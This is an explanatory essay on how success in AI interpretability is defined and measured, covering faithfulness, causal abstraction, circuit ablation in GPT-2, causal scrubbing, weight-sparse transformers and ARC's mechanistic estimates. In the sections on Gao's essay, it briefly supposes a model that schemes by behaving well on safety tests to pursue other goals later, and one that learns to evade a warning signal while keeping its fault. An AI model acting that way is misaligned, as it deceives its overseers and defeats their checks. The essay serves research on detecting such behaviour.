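# What Counts as Success in Interpreting AI Models, and Whether Explanations Make Models Better

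## What interpreting a model means, and why success has no agreed measure

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. Much of the literature calls it explainable AI, or XAI. Research on it grew quickly as models entered medicine, lending and the courts. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) counted more than 20,000 publications from the preceding five years. An explanation can be a heat map over a photograph, a diagram of part of a network, a rule, a sentence or a calculation. Researchers have not agreed on how to tell good explanations from bad ones, and some doubt that a single test could do it.

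### What a trained network is

Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, but the creators of a machine learning program specify only how it learns to make predictions (Beisbart, 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*). The most common approach is supervised learning, in which the program learns from examples labeled with the correct answer, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "not a cat".

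A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple function that, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations change with each input.

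Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, and this measure is the loss. For $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, a network $f$ with weights $w$ has the loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. The training program starts from random weights, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this many times. Nobody picks the individual weights, which in a large language model number in the billions, and none of them comes with a note on what it is for.

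Every explanation of a network falls somewhere between its trained weights and a summary such as "This network recognises cats". The weights describe what the network computes completely and exactly but are almost useless to a reader, while the summary is easy to read but leaves out nearly everything.

### The main kinds of explanation

An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. For images, it is usually a saliency map, a heat map of how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that a saliency map holds only for the input it was computed on, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

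Other explanations describe a model's internals. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. For example, the activations may shift in one direction when a text is in French. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They often test such claims by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the internal signal and observing what changes. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to predict some property. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. Work on features and circuits is called mechanistic interpretability, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out its unsolved questions.

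The remaining approach is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules, or a weighted sum of a few quantities. In the strictest sense of readable, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person could work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in reasonable time. He argues that no family of models is inherently simulatable. A deep enough decision tree or an unwieldy rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and to match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs so heavily engineered that they no longer make sense to a reader.

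### Ranking two classifiers, and ranking two explanations

Suppose two teams build cat classifiers, $f$ and $g$. Someone sets aside $m$ labelled photographs that neither team used in training and counts the mistakes:

$$\mathrm{Err}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) \neq y_j\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. If $f$ misclassifies 3% of the photographs and $g$ misclassifies 5%, $f$ is the better classifier by this measure, regardless of anyone's opinion.

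Two interpretability methods applied to $f$ alone might produce different heat maps, one over the ears and whiskers and the other over the eyes and tail. The held-out photographs are labelled for cats but not for reasons, so they can't show which map is right. An experimenter could test the maps by covering parts of the picture. Suppose the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.40 with the ears and whiskers hidden, and to 0.45 with the eyes and tail hidden. That seems to favour the first map slightly, but the training data contained no grey patches, so the patch itself may cause part of each fall. Or the network may respond to any three of the four cues, in which case each map is only partly right. The experimenter first has to define what it means for the network to "rely on" a feature, and different definitions can favour different maps. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability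 Claims to Generalise* (2026), even a well-designed metric risks validating structure no better than a random baseline if it lacks a precise target.

In the workshop talk *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez compared the desire for interpretability to the desire for "good predictions". Wanting good predictions is reasonable, but the goal has to be made concrete, for example as high average performance on test data, before anyone can compare methods. It is still an open question whether interpretability can be made concrete in the same way.

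### Faithful and plausible explanations

Asking people which heat map looks right would not settle the cat dispute. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains why by distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. People may find a heat map convincing because it matches how they recognise cats, while the network may be using the sofa in the background. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation, and for the same reason nobody can supply a reliable set of correct explanations to compare it with. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,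 along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

An explanation can also help its users without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that draws heat maps over text. When the model's answer is correct, the map highlights random content words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users trust the nicer-looking maps, so they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though every map is false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg admit the case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect.

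The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is more pressing for language models, because they can write out reasons for their own answers. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train these models makes such self-explanations plausible by default, while evaluating their faithfulness remains an open problem. The problem was still open in 2026, when *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* described a range of proxy tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to another. A network's weights and activations can all be inspected, at least by its owner, but this doesn't settle what the model's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg find no standard answer to that question in the literature, or to how two reasoning processes could be compared. Causal abstraction,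 a formal relation between a network and a simpler algorithm, is one attempt to supply an answer.

### What people want explanations for

In 2016, Lipton made the more basic complaint that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning", although researchers regularly called their models interpretable in papers. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, rather than that everyone shared a definition nobody had written down. He did find something in common among the reasons people gave for wanting interpretability. The usual scores for a classifier need only its predictions and the correct answers, so someone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those scores miss.

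He sorted these wants into five kinds. People want to trust a model. They want it to reveal causes in the world, as a model of patient records might suggest a link between smoking and cancer. They want it to perform as well in conditions unlike its training data. They also want information that helps them make decisions, and assurance that the model's own decisions are fair.

People want interpretations for different reasons, and an explanation that serves one purpose may not serve another. If trust means confidence that the model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without interpretation. A doctor who wants information may get it from a diagnostic model that points to similar past patients, but this sheds no light on the model's inner workings and would be of little help to an engineer worried about whether the model will work in new settings. Someone looking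 for causes wants to learn about lungs, but even a perfect account of the model describes only the associations in its data. A person who contests a decision as unfair needs an explanation whose claims could be proved false, and a way to get the decision changed. Lipton also sees a conflict between short-term and long-term goals in medicine, where choosing transparent models may increase doctors' trust now but sacrifice accuracy that would have improved care later. A single score would have to weigh these goals against one another, and no weighting is obviously right.

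*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* illustrates transfer with a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. The later magazine version of the paper adds a simpler case. If the only orange objects in a dataset are basketballs, an image classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball and still score well on held-out images from the same dataset. Held-out error can therefore rank a bad classifier highly. Much of the demand for explanations comes from cases like these.

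### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a machine learning system interpretable if it can be explained or shown to a person in "understandable terms". They concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, and they leave it to that person to judge what is understandable. Their account of when an explanation is needed has been more influential. Ad servers and postal-code sorters run without one, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for an explanation arises when the problem is incompletely stated.

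They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. The estimated position of a missile may be uncertain, but engineers can put a number on the uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified. It takes several forms:

- A scientist wants knowledge and has no complete way of stating what knowledge is.
- Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
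- A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or may omit a bias that nobody thought of.
- The system may optimise a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical program targets cholesterol and ignores whether patients will take the drug.
- Two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may each be clear while the right trade-off between them is not.

This account makes it hard to define a formal objective for explanations. Anyone who could write down everything they want from a model as a function could train on it directly, or at least measure it, and would have little need for an explanation. Lipton makes the same point about hiring, where a function that measured ethics and legality would go into the objective if anyone could write one. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that fairness and privacy researchers formalised some of their criteria, and that rigorous work then flourished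 without interpretability. Explanations are needed for the part of the goal that nobody has managed to write down, and scoring how well they serve that part would require writing it down.

The argument is good, but it applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. Some of the cases on the list involve goals that people can state but cannot check. "The car never leaves the road" is precise enough, even though no one can test it on every possible road, so a formal target for explanations that help with such cases is at least conceivable. More importantly, faithfulness does not depend on the goal. Whether a heat map matches what the network computes would have an answer even if nobody ever defined fairness. Incompleteness is therefore a strong objection to a formal measure of how useful an explanation is, but only a weak objection to a formal measure of how accurate it is. Measuring accuracy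 has a separate problem, which is that "reasoning process" needs a definition.

Some researchers think that a general definition is within reach. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call current research ill-posed and propose four conditions to repair it. The central one formalises the idea that a person can predict the model. Let $f$ be the model, $h$ a model in the user's head, and $\tau_X$ and $\tau_Y$ translations of inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The condition is

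$$\tau_Y\big(f(x)\big) = h\big(\tau_X(x)\big) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

One of the four conditions is that running the model and translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. Checking this on every input is infeasible even for small problems, because there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. The other three conditions require that the model compress its input to what matters for the task, that its concepts mean what the user's concepts mean, and that it take a form the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that the four conditions are sufficient. Their definition also assumes a description of the mental models available to the user, and finding that description is a large part of the original difficulty.

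### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of experiment rather than a formula. The experiments differ in cost and in how directly they test what people care about.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease, the experiment measures whether doctors diagnose better with them, and compares the improvement with that from explanations written by other people. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change to change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs a model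 uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

Proxy measures depend on earlier experiments with people. A shallow decision tree counts as a good result only if someone has already shown that people understand shallow trees and that understanding them helps with some task. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table of how well each method performs on each real task, from which researchers could learn which proxies predict success on which tasks. Later proposals take a similar approach, some using proxy tasks that stand in for a real goal. Others use actionability, which Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) define in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* as the extent to which insights enable decisions and interventions beyond interpretability research itself.

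The links between the levels are still mostly missing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study and only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. The figures are rough, since the researchers checked just 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for that to matter much.

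Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could advance before its theory did because predictive performance visibly improved, whereas explanation research has no comparably clear signal of progress. They are answering the objection that machine learning usually develops methods first and theory later.

### Formal success and better models

That reply conflates two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether anyone can formally define a successful explanation. The second is whether explanations make models better, for instance more accurate, more robust to disturbed inputs, or better at generalising to new data.

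A precise and faithful explanation can fail to improve anything. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. The definition is exact, and the explanation may describe the model perfectly, yet a rejected applicant gains nothing from learning that a different age would have changed the result. Likewise, a flawless account of the cat classifier might show that it relies on sofas, but this wouldn't help a laboratory that had no way to remove the dependence and no other photographs to train on.

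A model can also be improved without a formal measure of its explanations. A doctor who reads the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, and knows how hospitals treat asthma patients, can have the rule removed without scoring the explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44.1% said explanation methods had helped them significantly. The same share said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. These are self-reports from people who chose to answer, and those who found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond, but one person could consistently give both answers.

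The explanation that lowers a model's error most is not necessarily the best one, because a false explanation can also lead to a real improvement. Suppose a faulty heat map attributes a cat classifier's errors to the sofa, and the developers respond by collecting photographs of cats in gardens and streets. The classifier improves because the new photographs are more varied, and it would also have improved if the map had pointed to the carpet. To credit the explanation, the developers would need to know how much the same effort would have improved the classifier without it.

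## The view that success is a faithful account of the model's mechanism

Without an agreed measure of success, some researchers judge explanations by their accuracy rather than their usefulness. On this view, an explanation succeeds to the extent that it correctly describes how the network gets from input to output, and the long-term goal is a complete description. Supporters call this ambitious mechanistic interpretability, or reverse engineering. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares the goal to a very precise MRI scan of an AI model.

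### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), while others, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, were turning to more practical aims. He gave two reasons for trying to understand models even though less ambitious methods produce results sooner.

One reason to seek a faithful account of a model's mechanism is that its behaviour often fits several hypotheses. A model that passes every safety test may have the goals its developers intended, or it may be scheming, which means behaving well for now in order to pursue other goals later. The test results would be the same in both cases, but the model's internal workings would differ. Gao compares relying on behaviour to fixing a program by printing out a few values. Each run gives a little evidence, and the overall picture can mislead.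 A debugger, which lets the programmer look directly at the program's state, tends to expose several wrong assumptions at once.

His second reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, so researchers need knowledge that carries over to them. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Developers who know why it works can better predict which changes would break it. This argument assumes that lessons from small present-day models hold for larger and differently built ones, which is an empirical question.

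Gao concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it, much as AI companies have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. He proposes testing an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and seeing whether the model performs worse. He proposes testing a circuit by checking whether it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour being explained. Both tests rely on intervening in the network, and causal abstraction is the most developed theory of such interventions.

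### Causal abstraction

A network's weights describe it exactly, but not in a form a person can follow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore asks when a simple algorithm, built from steps a person understands, is a correct higher-level description of the network. Scientists who study weather or economies have a similar problem, but researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly, so they can test claims about its structure very strictly.

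The basic experiment is the interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, called the base, replaces the activations at one place inside it with those the network produced there on a second input, called the source, and then lets the computation continue. The experimenter makes the matching substitution in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$, and that a particular group of activations, $L$, holds $S$. The test goes as follows:

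1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at $L$. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6, but overwrite $L$ with the recorded activations.
3. Work out what the algorithm gives after the same substitution. $S$ is now 9 and $c$ is still 3, so the answer is 12.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

If $L$ held only $a$, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network ignored $L$, it would still output 6. The experiment therefore tests whether the network uses the information at $L$, which a probe cannot do.

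A single swap can still mislead. Suppose $L$ actually held $b + c$. The recorded value would be 11, the network would add $a = 1$, and the output would again be 12. A different source, such as (4, 5, 7), separates the two hypotheses, because the first still predicts 12 and the second predicts 13. Researchers therefore run many pairs of inputs and report the share on which network and algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. For a network $N$, an algorithm $A$ with one intermediate variable $S$, and a set of inputs $X$, it is

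$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the base input, $s$ is the source, and $N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when $L$ is set to the value it has on $s$. The algorithm's term is defined the same way. If there are several intermediate variables, each has its own source.

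Interchange intervention accuracy measures something that test accuracy misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that gives the right answer on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs, yet has an interchange intervention accuracy of only 81.25%. The algorithm it is compared with has two intermediate variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and the network disagrees with the algorithm on 6 of the 32 swaps. The 81.25% overstates the match, because in 8 of the swaps the base and the source are the same input, so nothing changes and a network with correct answers cannot fail. On the other 24 swaps, the network agrees with the algorithm 75% of the time.

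A score of 100% over all inputs means the algorithm is a perfect abstraction of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) considers this unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks and treats abstraction as a matter of degree. The 2021 paper with the adding network instead looked for the largest set of inputs on which the algorithm matched the network perfectly.

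Networks also tend to spread a quantity over many neurons, each of which helps to represent several other quantities, so swapping whole neurons would disturb those other quantities too. *Finding Alignments* instead rotates the activations to a new set of axes and swaps values along only some of them. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied causal abstraction to Alpaca, a language model. However, more freedom in choosing the axes makes it easier for a wrong algorithm to pass the test.

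### Testing a circuit by ablation

Causal abstraction tests a complete algorithm, but researchers who have only a candidate circuit often run two simpler tests. They ablate everything outside the circuit to see whether it is sufficient to preserve the behaviour, and they ablate only the circuit to see whether the behaviour breaks down, as it should if the circuit is necessary.

The best-known example concerns GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Like most language models, it is a transformer, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other layers, called MLPs, process each token separately. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes texts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary",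 and a simple way to find it is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

They found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that carry out roughly this method. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's activations with their averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed information about the names but kept information about sentence structure.

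Performance here is the average gap between the scores the model gives the right name and the wrong one. This gap was $F(M) = 3.56$ for the whole model. The gap for the circuit alone, $F(C)$, differed from it by $|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once. The gap fell by only 5%, because other heads, which do not normally copy the name, started copying it. They suspect that this compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test the idea. Another group of heads lowers the score of the right answer, which may reduce the penalty when the model is confidently wrong.

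The backup heads show why sufficiency is not enough. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who finds one of them has a sufficient circuit and has missed half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which the circuit and the model must remain similar when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

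$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. In the example with two circuits, removing the known one leaves the researcher's account with nothing, while the model carries on as before, so the gap is large.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. But a search that built up $K$ one head at a time to widen the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails this hardest test. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first layer is ablated.

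Knowing the circuit helped the researchers fool the model. Since the mechanism relies on spotting the repeated name, they added a sentence that also repeated the other name, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

Replacing a real activation with an average is questionable, because the network may never produce the average value and later parts of the network may depend on the variation that averaging removes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes using the activation from another, randomly chosen input. The network does produce this value, but it is unrelated to the current input. If the activation carries no information relevant to the task, the swap should not hurt performance.

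Causal scrubbing extends this idea to a whole hypothesis. The researcher has to state which parts of the network matter and what each of them computes. In Redwood's example, the input is a list of three numbers. Part A is supposed to compute whether the first number is greater than 3, part B whether the second is, and part D whether at least one of them is. Another part and the third number are supposed not to matter. The test has four steps:

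1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Starting at the output and working backwards, choose for each part that matters another random input on which it should compute the same thing. For part A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. For parts that supposedly don't matter, use activations from any random input.
4. Run the network on the resulting patchwork, and average its loss over many such runs.

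Redwood converts this average into a percentage:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both swap activations between inputs. The interchange interventions used in causal abstraction make swaps that should alter the output in a predicted way, whereas causal scrubbing makes as many swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and none should matter.

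Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string begins with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance with a detailed account of the first two heads, 84% with a detailed account of the third, and 72% with both. On a second model, a simple hypothesis about how it continues repeated patterns recovered 35%, and Redwood raised this to 86% by adding pathways.

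The more detailed hypothesis scored lowest because it allowed more swaps. An empty hypothesis, under which every part matters and no swap is allowed, would recover 100%. Researchers therefore can't rank explanations by this percentage without also measuring how much each one explains.

The results discouraged some of the people behind the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later wrote in the discussion of the post that he still considered it the most reasonable metric by a large margin, but that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. He wrote that he thought doing so was infeasible and wished the team had never tried. A member of the team admitted not knowing what a score such as 50% meant in practice. Another commenter replied that some explanations of toy models had passed, including one of a network that does modular arithmetic.

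### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Researchers can also try to build networks with simpler mechanisms. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

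The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which typically means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The program froze every node outside the circuit at its average over the model's general training data. Each node is one neuron or one channel (a single number that a layer or an attention head reads or writes). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) of similar overall ability. When the team ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

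The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average passes a threshold. Because this average shrinks as the text gets longer, the team predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for Gao's claim that understanding can reveal what ordinary tests would miss and can carry over to other models,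 though in this case only to other small models of about the same ability.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao measures progress by comparing these circuits with the 2022 one. The earlier circuit consists of over two dozen whole attention heads with 64 channels each, and the new ones explain behaviour of "roughly similar complexity" with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new ablation test is also slightly stricter, because it uses averages over all the training data, which preserve very little of what the task needs. The 2022 test used averages over sentences with the same grammar, which preserve much of it. But Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, whereas Gao's team trained new ones to be easy to explain, as Gao acknowledges. Matching a quotation mark is also probably easier than working out who received the drink.

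Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, partly because current chips work most efficiently on dense blocks of numbers. They do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. When the total number of weights was fixed, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights led to both smaller circuits and better predictions. The team analyzed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

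To extend the work to existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

Gao concedes in his essay that randomly picked neurons and connections in a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have understandable roles of their own, unlike the weights of dense models.

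Gao and colleagues state in an appendix that even the sparse circuits fall short of causal scrubbing. Nodes with supposedly the same meaning were interchangeable on only some tasks, and the circuits held up much less well when the irrelevant nodes were replaced with activations from random inputs than with averages. Gao writes that the strongest metrics anyone can think of, which he doesn't name, give "precisely zero" for all existing techniques. Since causal scrubbing gave 72% on the parenthesis model, he presumably has a stricter test or a larger model in mind. He concludes that the field has room to improve and should adopt stronger metrics step by step. But researchers can't use a metric to compare methods if every method scores zero on it, so for now they have to use weaker ones.

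### The objection from detail

A commenter under Gao's essay doubts that the goal of full understanding makes sense. If it means that one person could answer any question about a model without handing the work to another system, it is unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. A weaker goal is for the person to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time, but they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. A still weaker goal is to find good arguments that fall short of proof. The commenter was once more optimistic about these, but now finds them hard in practice too, because some components compensate for one another or work against one another. The GPT-2 circuit has both kinds. With the goal weakened this far, the commenter sees little reason to call the project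 ambitious.

Checking for hidden structure doesn't require anyone to hold the whole model in mind, as long as each component has few connections. This works for the quotation mark circuit, which handles the simplest behaviour in the study. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, and one person could inspect the other 32. The approach is already weaker for the next simplest behaviour, handled by the bracket circuit, where the count is 283, plus 1,217 more from components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description. They think this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

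Researchers can also look for compensation, as Wang and colleagues did when they ablated all the name movers together. Sparse training doesn't remove it, though. In the bracket circuit, a later layer repeated and amplified the depth signal. After checking that the two layers were redundant, the team deleted the later layer's contribution and scaled up the earlier one to make up for it. They warned that this kind of adjustment can hide overlapping functions if researchers use it freely.

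The value of a partial account depends on the question. A partial account could show that a model is scheming if it identified the mechanism responsible, but it could not rule out scheming, because the mechanism might lie in the unexplained part of the model. Gao's first argument requires a nearly complete account to rule out scheming, while his argument from future models requires a less complete one.

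Another commenter defends the ambitious approach over the alternatives, arguing that a model trained against a warning signal its developers don't fully understand may learn to avoid the signal and keep the fault. Understanding might let developers correct the fault at its source, and it might be harder to evade. Even the sceptical commenter likes most of the research and expects it to hold up better than other approaches through changes in how AI systems work.

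Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible and describes the work as a bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded. He and his colleagues also expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be so large that people might need automated tools to understand them. These tools would help with the volume of detail, but part of the understanding would then be in another system, which the commenter's definition rules out.

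## The view that success is an estimate or proof about the model's behaviour

Some researchers would accept an explanation that no person ever reads. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects the structure of neural networks to be far too complex for people to understand in full. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations written in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to calculate how a network behaves. Such an explanation could be as long as the network and just as hard to read.

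On this view, an explanation is good if it gives an accurate estimate of the model's behaviour. According to ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), explaining a model trained to reduce some loss means giving a mechanistic estimate of that loss. "Mechanistic" means, roughly, that the estimate is deduced from the model's weights, not extrapolated from sampled outputs. ARC's examples mostly use accuracy in place of loss, since the two are closely related. If a model picks one of ten answers, someone who has not looked at its weights might estimate that it is right 10% of the time. This is a crude mechanistic estimate, and any structure that researchers find in the weights should help them improve it. Researchers can rank two explanations by how close their estimates are to the true accuracy, without asking anyone which is more convincing.

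### Competing with random sampling

Running a model on many random inputs gives a close estimate of its true accuracy. If a single output has variance $V$, the average of $N$ outputs has an expected squared error of $V/N$. For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, $V = 0.953 \times 0.047 \approx 0.045$, so the estimate from 10,000 runs is typically within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. ARC therefore compares the squared error of a mechanistic estimate with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation.

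Sampling works badly for rare events, which are ARC's main concern. Suppose a program flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If a researcher can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately and multiply the three to get a $10^{-18}$ probability of catastrophe. This takes about 3 million runs, whereas plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$.

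ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$. Its input has two parts: a context $c$, which sets the question, and a part $x$, over which the output is averaged. The principle says that every network architecture has an estimator $G$, and that for any weights $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, with which $G$ meets three requirements at every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

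1. $G$ uses no more computation, up to a constant factor, than $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

3. $G$ is mechanistic.

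Without the context, the explanation could just contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. With enough possible contexts, there are too many answers to include in the explanation.

An example from ARC illustrates the third requirement. A rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but an estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer $100/2^n$, because it has no structural reason to think that the other inputs behave like the 100 it checked. ARC believes that if the network does output 1 on every input, there is a short explanation of why, which would let the estimator answer 1.

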